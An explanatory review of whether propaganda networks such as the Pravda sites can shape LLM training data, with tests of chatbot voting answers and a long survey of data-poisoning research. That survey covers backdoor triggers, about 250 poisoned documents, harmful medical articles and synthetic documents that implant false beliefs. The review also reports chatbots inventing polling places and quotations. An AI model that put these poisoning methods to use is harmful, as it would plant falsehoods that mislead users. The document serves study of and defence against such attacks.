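People in these circles have at least thought about training data. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, told a conference there that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI", according to The Decoder. This shows what one pro-Russian propagandist hoped to achieve, but it doesn't reveal the plans of the people who run the Pravda sites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, nevertheless describes the network as "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain models. The public evidence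 seems to support the weaker conclusion that grooming is a plausible motive, perhaps one of several.

Whether crawlers can read the pages matters more to what models learn than the motive does, and crawlers can read them. The main English-language site has a robots.txt file, which specifies where crawlers may go, and a sitemap, which lists its pages. These make the site easy to copy, but many ordinary websites have both, so they don't prove an unusual plan. DFRLab found that Common Crawl began archiving the site much more heavily in November 2024, though it still captured only a small part of what the site published.

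Unlike the text about Mackey's memes, a Pravda page presents its claim as news, usually with no sign that anyone disputes it. Deduplication should remove most repeated copies of an English article, but it is less likely to catch translations, which share few words with the original. A developer building an English-only corpus would discard most translations, but one building a multilingual model might keep the same story in many languages.

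Disinformation can also enter training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, nearly four fifths of them in Russian or Ukrainian. A link alone adds almost nothing to a text corpus. But if an editor also wrote the claim into the article, it would appear there without the Pravda site's broken layout and might pass quality filters more easily.

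### Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency

Doppelgänger is a Russian campaign that began in 2022 and is named after its copies of real news websites. According to Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda*, its main themes are that sanctions on Russia don't work, that Ukraine's army is barbaric and neo-Nazi, that Ukrainian refugees are a burden on Europe, and that the West is full of hatred for Russians. Some of these are opinions or exaggerations that a fact-checker would struggle to mark true or false.

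The campaign copied the designs of familiar newspapers so that human readers might trust its articles. Text extraction removes the logo and layout and leaves a news article that presents the claim as fact. The campaign also ran its own news site, Reliable Russian News, which Common Crawl archived throughout 2023. DFRLab tested one model and could not get it to reproduce any of the site's articles.

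The way a campaign builds its web pages can keep their text out of a corpus. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, built many of its pages so that the article appears only after the browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software doesn't run scripts. DFRLab checked several archived Glassbridge pages and found no article text in any of them. Press releases on the network's sites used ordinary web code, and Common Crawl archived those in full.

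In 2024, the US Justice Department tied Doppelgänger to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm working for the Russian government. Leaked files from that firm are the most direct evidence that Russian operators want to influence chatbots. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 documents and screenshots from May 2023 to April 2026. A plan for Germany reported that the project had created 200,000 web pages. It set monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Another plan proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia, in which editors would find the most-read pages and insert claims favourable to Russia, including invented crimes by a leading politician.

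European officials and researchers told Bloomberg's reporters that they believed the files were genuine, and Bloomberg confirmed through internet address records that 42 websites shown in the screenshots had existed. But planning documents show what a contractor promised or hoped to do, and a contractor has an interest in impressing its clients. The word "train" is also ambiguous. It could mean getting pages into a future model's training corpus, or just feeding articles to existing chatbots in the hope that they would remember them.

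Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, created in January 2026, which their internet provider suspended that June. A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last without many editors to keep them up to date. That would be a serious weakness in a site meant to win readers, but a crawler needs to visit only once. The format may help false claims get past filters, since most of each page would be accurate, well-written encyclopedia text with a few false sentences added. But a developer who removes near-duplicates might discard the whole page because it resembles the real Wikipedia article. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that she worried most about smaller languages, for which AI companies may not have enough specialists to keep manipulative sources out of their training data.

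## Chatbot errors about voting compared with known false claims

Researchers can look for absorbed disinformation by comparing chatbots' wrong answers about voting with lies that campaigners are known to have spread. The best-known collection of wrong answers comes from the AI Democracy Projects, whose testers got the "Vote by Text" answer from Llama 2. That is the only answer the group describes that clearly resembles a known voting hoax, and other explanations for it are more likely than absorbed disinformation.

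### The January 2024 test

More than 40 election officials, researchers and journalists met at Columbia University in January 2024 to question five models: GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 and Mixtral. Angwin and colleagues took some questions from election offices' pages of common queries and misconceptions, and others from recent local controversies. The participants also wrote their own. Software sent each question to all five models at once, and a team of two to six people voted on the answers.

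Majorities of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers rated inaccurate. The rate was nearly half for Claude and more than 60% for the other three chatbots.

These figures come from a small sample and describe models that their developers have long since replaced. Team members voted aloud or by a show of hands and could see which model had written each answer, which may have swayed them. The biggest weakness for finding absorbed falsehoods is that each model answered each question only once, so readers can't check whether an error recurs, which is the easiest sign of a repeated falsehood to check.

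Meta called the findings "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2 through a developer interface. It said that Meta AI, its public product, mostly sent people to official sources when given the same questions. This is a reasonable objection to using the test to estimate how many voters got bad information, although some public chatbots did run on Llama 2. The objection matters less to the question of what a model has learned. A developer interface probably gives a better view of that, because fewer of a product's safeguards affect the answers.

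### Conflicting accounts of the text-voting question

According to Angwin and colleagues, the testers asked "How can I vote by SMS in California?", which assumes that voting by SMS is possible. Burke, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the testers asked whether people could vote by text. A model that answers yes to Burke's version generates the false claim itself rather than just accepting a false premise. Angwin and colleagues quote the question word for word, so their version is probably correct.

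The accounts also differ on what Mixtral said. Burke wrote that Mixtral and Llama 2 both "went off the rails", but quoted only Llama 2. Angwin and colleagues reported that Mixtral began with "¡Hablo español!" and gave outdated registration deadlines, but correctly said that voting by text was not an option. In an opinion article carried by the Las Vegas Sun (2024), Nelson and Angwin wrote that Mixtral first said text voting isn't allowed, then replied "¡Hablo español!" when the tester persisted and asked how to do it.

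These accounts are compatible if "off the rails" referred to the Spanish. None of the three quotes Mixtral as telling Californians to vote by text, and the testers' own report says the opposite. A reader of Burke's article could still conclude that two models had said this, which would have hinted at a shared source. The three accounts don't describe how GPT-4, Claude and Gemini answered the question.

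### Causes of the other errors

The testers recorded whether an answer was wrong, not why. The examples they describe in detail fit the rival explanations roughly as follows:

| Likely explanation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Outdated fact | Registration in Nevada closing weeks before the election (four models); old polling places in Phoenix (Gemini) |
| Fabrication | Unverifiable quotations from Georgia's secretary of state, and a registration link that didn't work (Mixtral) |
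| Omission | Student cards missing from the list of ID accepted in North Carolina (four models) |
| Misapplied rule | Postal voting in Los Angeles only for people who are disabled or over 65 (Llama 2); campaign hats allowed at Texas polling places (GPT-4) |
| Accepted false premise | "Vote by Text" (Llama 2) |
| Resemblance to a campaign | "Vote by Text" (Llama 2); election fraud in Georgia as an open question (Claude) |

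Most of the examples are in the first four rows, and some could go in more than one. The rule Llama 2 gave for Los Angeles is close to the actual rule in Texas, so the model may have learned something true and attached it to the wrong state. Gemini's wrong addresses are also hard to classify. Angwin and colleagues describe many of them as outdated, while Nelson and Angwin's article mentions "imaginary polling places". Someone would need old lists of polling places to tell the outdated addresses from the invented ones.

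Some answers would have looked like voter suppression if a person had published them. When asked where to vote in ZIP code 19121, a mostly Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that no voting precinct in the country had that code. The experts unanimously rated this answer harmful. But Gemini may have taken the question too literally, since ZIP codes aren't precinct codes. An answer's potential harm is therefore weak evidence that it came from deliberate disinformation.

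None of the five models correctly said that Texas bans a MAGA hat at the polls. GPT-4 said that the hat was allowed, while Claude implied that it was up to the poll workers. Because the models failed in different ways, their errors more likely came from trouble applying a general ban on campaign emblems to a particular hat than from a common false source.

Claude's answer about voter fraud in Georgia comes closest to the themes of an actual campaign. The response was that it had no definitive evidence either way and that reasonable people could disagree. People who promoted the stolen-election story wanted the public to doubt the result, and the answer had that effect. A model might also produce this answer if its developer had trained it to avoid taking sides on politics. All five models accurately handled the most heavily promoted falsehood in the test, that the 2020 election was stolen.

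### Possible sources of "Vote by Text"

The 2016 images told Hillary Clinton's supporters to text her first name to a five-digit number. Llama 2 made the same basic claim, that people can vote by text, and the hoax was old enough to be in its training data. But in the sentences that Burke quotes, Llama 2 gave no number or candidate's name, and described the service as "a secure and easy-to-use system" that works on any mobile device. The best-known images didn't mention a service called "Vote by Text". Most of the surviving text about the hoax also describes it as false, so learning a lot about it should have made a model more likely to reject the claim.

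A model could also have learned the parts of this answer from true text. By 2003, viewers of *American Idol* were voting by text. Civic groups invite people to text a keyword to a short number for help with registration, and California texts updates about postal ballots to voters who sign up for them. Pages on these topics put "vote", "text" and sometimes "California" close together.

Other true pages describe remote voting in real elections. Many states let military and overseas voters return their ballots electronically. California accepts them by fax, and in 2018 West Virginia let some of these voters use a phone app. In Britain, some people in Liverpool and Sheffield voted by text in the 2002 local elections. Pages about voting apps are also more likely than a meme to discuss security and mobile devices, as Llama 2's answer did. Llama 2 could have blended true pages like these into a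 false answer, much as Miao and Kearns' simple models combined true pairs of items into false film records.

The question itself may explain most of the answer. It included the state and the method, so Llama 2 added only an obvious name and some reassuring adjectives. A model that goes along with a false premise and makes up a detail could have given this answer even if nobody had ever posted the hoax images. Nobody seems to have traced the answer to any training text, so the hoax may still have made a "yes" slightly more likely.

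A partial check would be easy because the testers used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which anyone can download. Someone could ask it the text-voting question a few hundred times, then ask how to vote by voicemail or at a cash machine. If it invented a "Vote by Voicemail" just as often, the 2016 hoax would add little to the explanation. If it accepted only the text-voting premise, the case that it had learned the false claim would be stronger, although the true pages about texting could also explain the difference.

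### A test with matched claims

A fuller version of this check would pair, say, 40 false claims about voting that somebody demonstrably campaigned for with similar claims that nobody is known to have promoted. For example, "you can vote by text" might be paired with "you can vote at a cash machine", and the old hoax that one party votes on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday with a claim that the day depends on a voter's surname. People who have heard neither claim in a pair should find them equally believable, because campaigners presumably choose lies that people will fall for.

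The tester then asks about every claim in a neutral way ("Can I vote by text in California?") and a leading way ("How do I vote by text in California?"). The tester asks the model each question 25 times, with search off and random sampling on. That gives 1,000 answers for each combination of claim type and wording. Graders who don't know which claims were promoted by a campaign count the answers that affirm the false claim.

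The table shows three possible outcomes. All the counts are invented, and each is out of 1,000 answers.

| Outcome | Campaigned, neutral | Matched, neutral | Campaigned, leading | Matched, leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28 | 220 | 215 |
| B | 120 | 30 | 310 | 220 |
| C | 5 | 30 | 60 | 220 |

In outcome A, leading questions produce over seven times as many false answers as neutral ones, but whether anyone had campaigned for the claim makes almost no difference, so the model is accepting the questions' premises. In outcome B, the claims that someone had campaigned for produce 90 more false answers than their partners with either wording, which suggests that the model has learned something from text about them. In outcome C, the campaigned claims produce fewer false answers than their partners, as one would expect if fact-checks or post-training had taught the model to reject well-known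 hoaxes.

A tester who asked only leading questions about claims that campaigns had spread would find 22% false answers in outcome A and 31% in outcome B, and might blame disinformation both times. The tester would also need the neutral questions and the matched claims to tell the two outcomes apart.

The 1,000 answers in each column are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because 25 of them concern the same claim. Four claims that the model nearly always affirms could produce the whole gap of 90. It is safer to compare the claims pair by pair. If campaigning made no difference, the campaigned claim would get more false answers in about half of the 40 pairs (leaving out ties). Suppose it does so in 29. The probability of 29 or more by chance is

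$$\frac{1}{2^{40}}\sum_{k=29}^{40}\binom{40}{k} \approx 0.003$$

so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Even then, the disinformation itself might not be the cause. The model could have learned the claims from news coverage of the campaigns or from people the campaigns had convinced. The campaigns' claims may also have been more plausible than the claims they were matched with, in some way that the matching missed. The tester could check for this by repeating the experiment on a model whose training cutoff came before the campaigns began. That model can't have learned from them, so if it shows the same gap, plausibility is the better explanation.

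Varying the wording on a large scale is practical. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) combined 573 questions with 22 variations to make 12,606 prompts. They put these to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, with and without online search. Some variations added a statement such as "I am a Democrat", and every model was at least somewhat sensitive to these. Some models' answers also changed abruptly in ways that matched no announced update, so a tester should collect answers about both halves of a pair at the same time. The researchers' own analyses had other aims, such as examining how models described the candidates.

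### Voting answers since 2024

Later tests of chatbots' answers about voting have not paired claims in this way, but several included known false claims. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* (2024) tested five chatbots on 4 and 5 November 2024, using five false claims that were circulating before the election. Perplexity rejected all five, and Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI rejected four each. Google's AI summaries didn't appear for any of the claims. The free version of ChatGPT did not clearly reject any.

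One of the claims, based on a video purporting to show Haitian migrants voting illegally in Georgia, came from a known campaign. Copilot correctly attributed the video to Russian influence actors. ChatGPT neither asserted nor denied the false claim, saying that officials would need to investigate it thoroughly. The rumours in the test were only days or weeks old, almost certainly too recent for any of the chatbots to have learned them in training, so the test measured search and safeguards. Copilot and Perplexity both ran on OpenAI's technology, which also suggests that ChatGPT's weights weren't the main problem.

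Two studies from 2026 found chatbots much better at rejecting well-known false claims than at giving fully correct information. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models with web search on questions about ten states. They collected 2,400 answers, half in English and half in Spanish. Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. But when the researchers asked leading questions built on false or misleading claims, the models refuted 91% in English. They affirmed four of 300 in English and seven of 300 in Spanish.

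These counts of affirmations are very rough, because a language model graded the answers. Analysts who checked a 5% sample put the model's accuracy at 92% to 100%, and even a 2% error rate would exceed the share of English answers it marked as affirming a claim.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, got a similar result. Its vice president Lawrence Norden described the study in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept pressing when the chatbots disagreed. The chatbots disputed every theory, yet a third of their answers contained a factual error. So a chatbot can reject a planted lie while making up or misstating something else, and a count of errors alone would not show that it had rejected the lie.

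Both studies used claims that journalists and officials had already debunked at length. De la Fuente and colleagues noticed that the models did better on specific allegations about past elections than on vaguer claims. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The researchers think vague claims are harder for the media to debunk. The models may also have had good reason to hedge here, because North Carolina ordered a new congressional election after an illegal absentee-ballot operation in 2018. Neither study shows how models would respond to an obscure local hoax that nobody has fact-checked.

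Estimates of ordinary error vary widely:

- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google AI's in late 2025, and in none from either in early 2026. The second round covered fewer states, and at least 79 of its 402 responses were bare lists of links, which left little text that could be wrong.
- A study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
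- Leaving aside answers that were merely incomplete, de la Fuente and colleagues classed 12% of the English answers to ordinary questions as outdated or inaccurate, and 18% of the Spanish ones.

The studies used different questions and defined errors differently, so they can't show a reliable trend since 2024. An overall error rate also doesn't show where the false answers came from.

None of these studies seems to have traced a wrong answer about voting to a disinformation campaign. The closest candidates are the few false claims that models affirmed in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, but the researchers had put those claims in the questions. Many of the other errors have an obvious innocent source. Five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with their signature, because the state had temporarily changed the rule. All six gave an outdated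 answer in at least one language about undated postal ballots in Pennsylvania, a shared error that came from the law as it stood before a court changed it in 2025.

One error did look like a classic voting hoax, in which people post a false date so that voters miss the election. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the 2026 election as 4 November, a day late. But the 2025 elections were on 4 November, so the model had probably given the previous year's date.

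De la Fuente and colleagues also found that about 60% of the citations in the chatbots' answers to ordinary questions were to government sources, and they saw no evidence in the citations of "successful training data manipulation". This is reassuring about the search results, but citations show which pages a chatbot retrieved, not what its weights contain. Government pages may not always be reliable, either. Norden said he didn't know what chatbots would do if formerly trusted agencies began to publish false information about elections.

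The answers without citations are probably better evidence of what the weights contain, since the model had likely not searched the web. Only about a third of these answers were accurate and complete, and fewer than one in ten of the Spanish ones were. The weights evidently contained much less information about voting rules than the models' usual answers suggested. Testing whether the models had also learned any campaign's disinformation would require turning search off for every question and including matched claims.

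## Experiments that train models on planted falsehoods

Researchers can train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with some falsehoods mixed in, then compare their answers. The amount of false text needed to plant a claim depends on the claim and on the other training text about the subject.

### Small shares of false text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) planted bad medical advice in the Pile, a public training corpus. They had an OpenAI model write 50,000 fake medical articles, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. They trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. Fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training data. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, using much smaller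 shares of false text.

Reviewers read hundreds of passages that the models had written from short openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment", and judged whether each could harm a patient. The smallest share of false text that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages was 0.001%, which is about 1.05 million tokens, or roughly 1,750 fake articles of average length. The fake articles had this effect even though the Pile contains a lot of genuine medical text, most of it from the research database PubMed.

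The reviewers checked for harm rather than for copies of particular planted claims. A model trained on many reckless articles might also invent reckless advice, so the results probably include both repeated and invented claims.

Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on the 4-billion-parameter models: a prompt telling the model to follow evidence-based medicine, relevant research abstracts added to the prompt, and further training on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. But nobody had trained these models to follow instructions or use documents in a prompt, so the same remedies might work better in a chatbot. (The team also built a separate method for screening a model's output.)

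According to NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. The researchers poisoned only models they had trained themselves, though NYU Langone's summary wrongly says they also injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### Planted claims after post-training

A base model's errors matter less if post-training removes them. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text, and then post-trained it following a published recipe.

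In one version of the experiment, the planted text favoured one side in each of 100 comparisons. Half were between products, such as two brands of printer. The other half were factual, and the planted text always favoured the false side, with claims such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest or Napoleon being born before Julius Caesar. The researchers wrote 50 questions about each comparison and used 40 for training and 10 for testing. They counted a success when the model gave a higher probability to an answer with the planted claim than to one with the opposite claim.

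After post-training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. When asked about Texas and California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller, with 121,500 square miles against California's 126,500, both far too low. If the planted text didn't contain those figures, the model had learned a false claim and then made up numbers to support it. In that case, an investigator who searched the corpus for the numbers would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model had made up the whole answer.

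Post-training did mostly remove another planted behaviour, in which a secret trigger phrase was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests. The difference may be that the post-training data included many examples of refusing harmful requests, but probably nothing about the size of Texas. If so, developers can remove a falsehood more easily if they know about it.

These experiments used a large amount of planted text for each comparison. They divided 0.1% of 100 billion tokens among 100 comparisons, which is a million tokens each. Each comparison had only 40 training questions, so if each question and answer took 50 tokens, it would have to appear about 500 times to fill that space. Zhang and colleagues argue that planted beliefs would get past most filters because they are written in ordinary English. That seems right for filters that look for spam or toxic language, but a developer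 who removes duplicates would delete most of these copies.

The researchers consider 0.1% of the training data a realistic share for an attacker to alter. They cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before it is copied for training, which would affect up to 0.27% of the corpus they used. But a campaign about one subject couldn't make use of all those edits, since a claim about voting by text would look out of place in most Wikipedia articles.

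Zhang and colleagues also report that poisoning can survive post-training when it makes up only 0.001% of the training data, the same share as in the medical study. But that result is for a trigger phrase that makes the model produce gibberish, and they didn't test false beliefs at that share.

### Why 250 documents were enough for a trigger

The poisoned share of the training data can be misleading if the number of poisoned documents matters instead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained most of them on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger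 phrase, then random tokens.

With 250 documents, every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was noticeably degraded at an increase of 50, and the increase exceeded 200 with 250 or 500 documents.

The experiment taught the model a response to a trigger, not a false belief, so it doesn't show that 250 web pages can teach any chatbot a lie. No other text in the corpus showed what should follow the trigger, so the model had nothing to unlearn. A claim about a much-discussed subject has to compete with everything else written about it.

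A rough formula shows why this matters. Suppose $F$ pages in a corpus answer yes to a question and $T$ pages answer no. A base model that simply matched these frequencies would say yes with probability

$$p \approx \frac{F}{F+T}$$

For the trigger, $T$ is zero, so $p$ is 1 however much unrelated text the corpus contains. The model still needs enough examples to learn the pattern, which may be why 100 documents were too few. Now consider a hypothetical corpus in which 250 pages say Americans can vote by text and 10,000 say they can't. Here $p$ is about 2.4%. If the corpus were 20 times larger but still had only 250 false pages, it would contain about 200,000 true ones, and $p$ would fall to 0.12%. The campaign would need 5,000 false pages to get back to 2.4%. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why a constant number of documents could be enough for a trigger but not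 for a contested claim.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned models during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They taught a model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But the extra data consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of examples in which the model refused a harmful request always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when opposing text greatly outnumbers planted text.

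Estimates for larger models depend heavily on whether they use the number of planted documents or those documents' share of the training data. The table scales each experiment's share up to the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training mix.

| Experiment | Training tokens | Planted tokens | Share | Same share of 5.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical text (Alber and colleagues) | 104.7 billion | about 1.05 million | 0.001% | 59 million |
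| False comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | 5.9 billion |
| Gibberish trigger (Souly and colleagues, largest model) | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | 9.5 million |

The Pravda network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, or 1.8 billion tokens if they average 500 tokens each. The articles are in many languages and cover thousands of subjects, and most never reach Common Crawl. The network could therefore supply far more text than the medical experiment needed, even if that experiment were scaled up, but much less than the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used.

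The amount of false text relative to other text on the same subject probably matters more than its raw count or its share of the whole corpus. An obscure claim could therefore behave much like a trigger. If somebody invented a phone-voting scheme for one small county and nobody wrote a rebuttal, $T$ would be close to zero. The size of the corpus would then offer little protection, though these experiments don't test whether a few hundred pages would be enough.

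### Repetition and varied wording

The 2024 paper *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found that each time a fact appears in training, the model makes it a little more probable, then gradually forgets it. A fact that appears too rarely never accumulates enough probability, which would explain why models are poor at rare facts. Models trained on duplicated text forget faster. A hoax copied word for word a thousand times may therefore affect a model less than the number of copies suggests, even if the copies survive deduplication.

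The best evidence on how much text it takes to implant a false claim in a model comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They used another language model to write news stories, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents as if a false claim were true. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to be an assistant, on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false claims this way, usually one per model, using 40,000 documents for each claim.

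In tests with varying numbers of documents, the models usually began to accept a claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is 8 to 40 times as many documents as it took to plant the gibberish trigger. The ratio is only a rough guide because the two experiments used different models and kinds of training, but it is another reason not to apply the figure of 250 documents to false beliefs.

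Repetition could partly replace new documents. With the length of training held constant, using far fewer distinct documents and repeating each one more often did not reduce the model's acceptance of the more plausible claims, but it did reduce acceptance of implausible ones. For one of these, acceptance in open-ended answers fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained on 2,000 distinct documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once.

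Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by comparing 40,000 paraphrases of one description with 40,000 documents written from many different prompts. Both worked about equally well when someone asked the model directly about the claim, but the varied documents made it much more likely to use the claim in other tasks. This might explain part of the gap that Tian and Rizoiu found between their models' answers to direct questions and their choices in a card game, although the tasks were also very different.

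Documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another. Realism mattered much less. Some of the original documents had obvious flaws, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. The Pravda sites' clumsy translations may therefore do little to stop a model from learning the sites' claims. The translations are more likely to matter earlier, when a developer filters out low-quality pages.

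### Contradiction and source reliability

A false claim also tends to take hold less firmly when it conflicts with what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability the model assigned to each false claim before being trained on it. This probability predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most of their measures (an $r^2$ of 1 would mean perfect prediction).

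By this standard, the text-voting claim is probably easier to implant than an absurd one. It conflicts with election law, but Americans do many other official things by phone. Most election offices' pages also contradict it only indirectly, by leaving texting out of the list of ways to vote.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) compares training a model on repeated false text to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people find a claim more believable after hearing it several times. But people can also consider who is making the claim. If models learned less from unreliable sources, a propaganda site would influence them less than a reliable site with the same number of pages.

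There is some reason to think models could do this. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models settled conflicts between documents by how often each claim appeared. They also cite *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), which proposes that a model might pick up signs of reliability during training and then learn more from documents that have them.

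Slocum and colleagues found that models accepted false claims to about the same degree whether the people and institutions in the training documents were real and well known, invented but believable, or missing altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced acceptance on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

The test did not cover two situations that matter for propaganda. None of the rewritten documents attributed the claim to a source with a reputation for lying. Every document also supported the same claim, so the training data contained no conflicts between reliable and unreliable sources. A model might still learn less from RT than from Reuters when the two disagree.

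Some models take a source's reliability into account when the prompt states it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave four models a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. As the stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, the study's measure of deference to the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model. It hardly changed for a GPT model, and a Qwen model deferred about a quarter of the time at every stated reliability. Labelling an unreliable site could therefore help some chatbots discount it when they search the web, even if the same label had no effect during pretraining.

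### How firmly models hold implanted claims

A model might repeat a planted sentence without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether models applied the false claims to related tasks, maintained them when challenged, and represented them internally in the same way as true claims. The researchers call this combination "belief depth". "Belief" here refers only to how the model behaves and what researchers can measure inside it.

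Researchers trained one model on the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether it used this claim, they asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintenance. In tasks like these, trained models regularly relied on the false claims, except for some of the most absurd ones.

To challenge the planted claims, the researchers told a model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The trained models stuck to most of the claims and often defended them with details from the fake documents. Extra reasoning didn't help much either. When the team implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, it changed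 its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

For the internal test, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it represents a statement as true or false. Ordinary probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to pick out false claims, including implanted ones, this time in a model with 8 billion parameters. The results depended on how plausible the claim was.

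| Kind of claim | Example | Could the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, for every claim |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | No, for three of five claims |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
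| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The absurd claims were also the easiest to dislodge. The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to criticise a text. A tester who asks only one kind of question could therefore conclude that the model had learned the claim or that it hadn't, depending on the question.

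False claims supplied in a prompt had a much weaker effect than those learned in training. Slocum and colleagues found that a convincing prompt could make a model use a false claim in related tasks, but the model often gave it up under pressure. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that when the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always said that the prompt was the source, whereas versions trained on documents about the fact stated it as their own knowledge.

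This suggests a way to tell a learned falsehood from a retrieved one. A tester could turn search on, ask the chatbot where a false claim came from, and then dispute the claim. If the chatbot stood by it without citing a source, that would suggest it had learned the claim in training. The evidence would be weak, though, because developers can train a chatbot to defend its answers or agree with its users, wherever the claim came from.

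Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models showed the same pattern, though the researchers trained them on fake conversations because they couldn't train them on plain documents. A larger model has learned more facts that contradict a lie, but it also learns more from each example.

### Text that labels a claim false

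Much of the surviving text about the vote-by-text images repeats the instruction in order to say that it is false. The main experimental evidence suggests that models trained on such text may not reliably learn the denial.

Slocum and colleagues added warnings to their fake documents. Some began with a short notice that the content was false, and others with a longer introduction explaining which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief only in absurd claims. The models still accepted more plausible claims despite the warnings.

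One possible reason is that a warning takes up only a few tokens, while the rest of the document contains hundreds that make the false claim more probable. A model could in principle learn to produce such text only after a warning, but the standard version of the experiment suggests that models learn this restriction only partly. In that version, every document followed a special tag. The tag made the models less likely to mention the false claim in unrelated conversations, but they still asserted it when asked about the subject without the tag.

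General warnings about the technique didn't make a model more resistant either. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing how researchers implant false beliefs, then implanted false beliefs in it. The model accepted them as readily as before.

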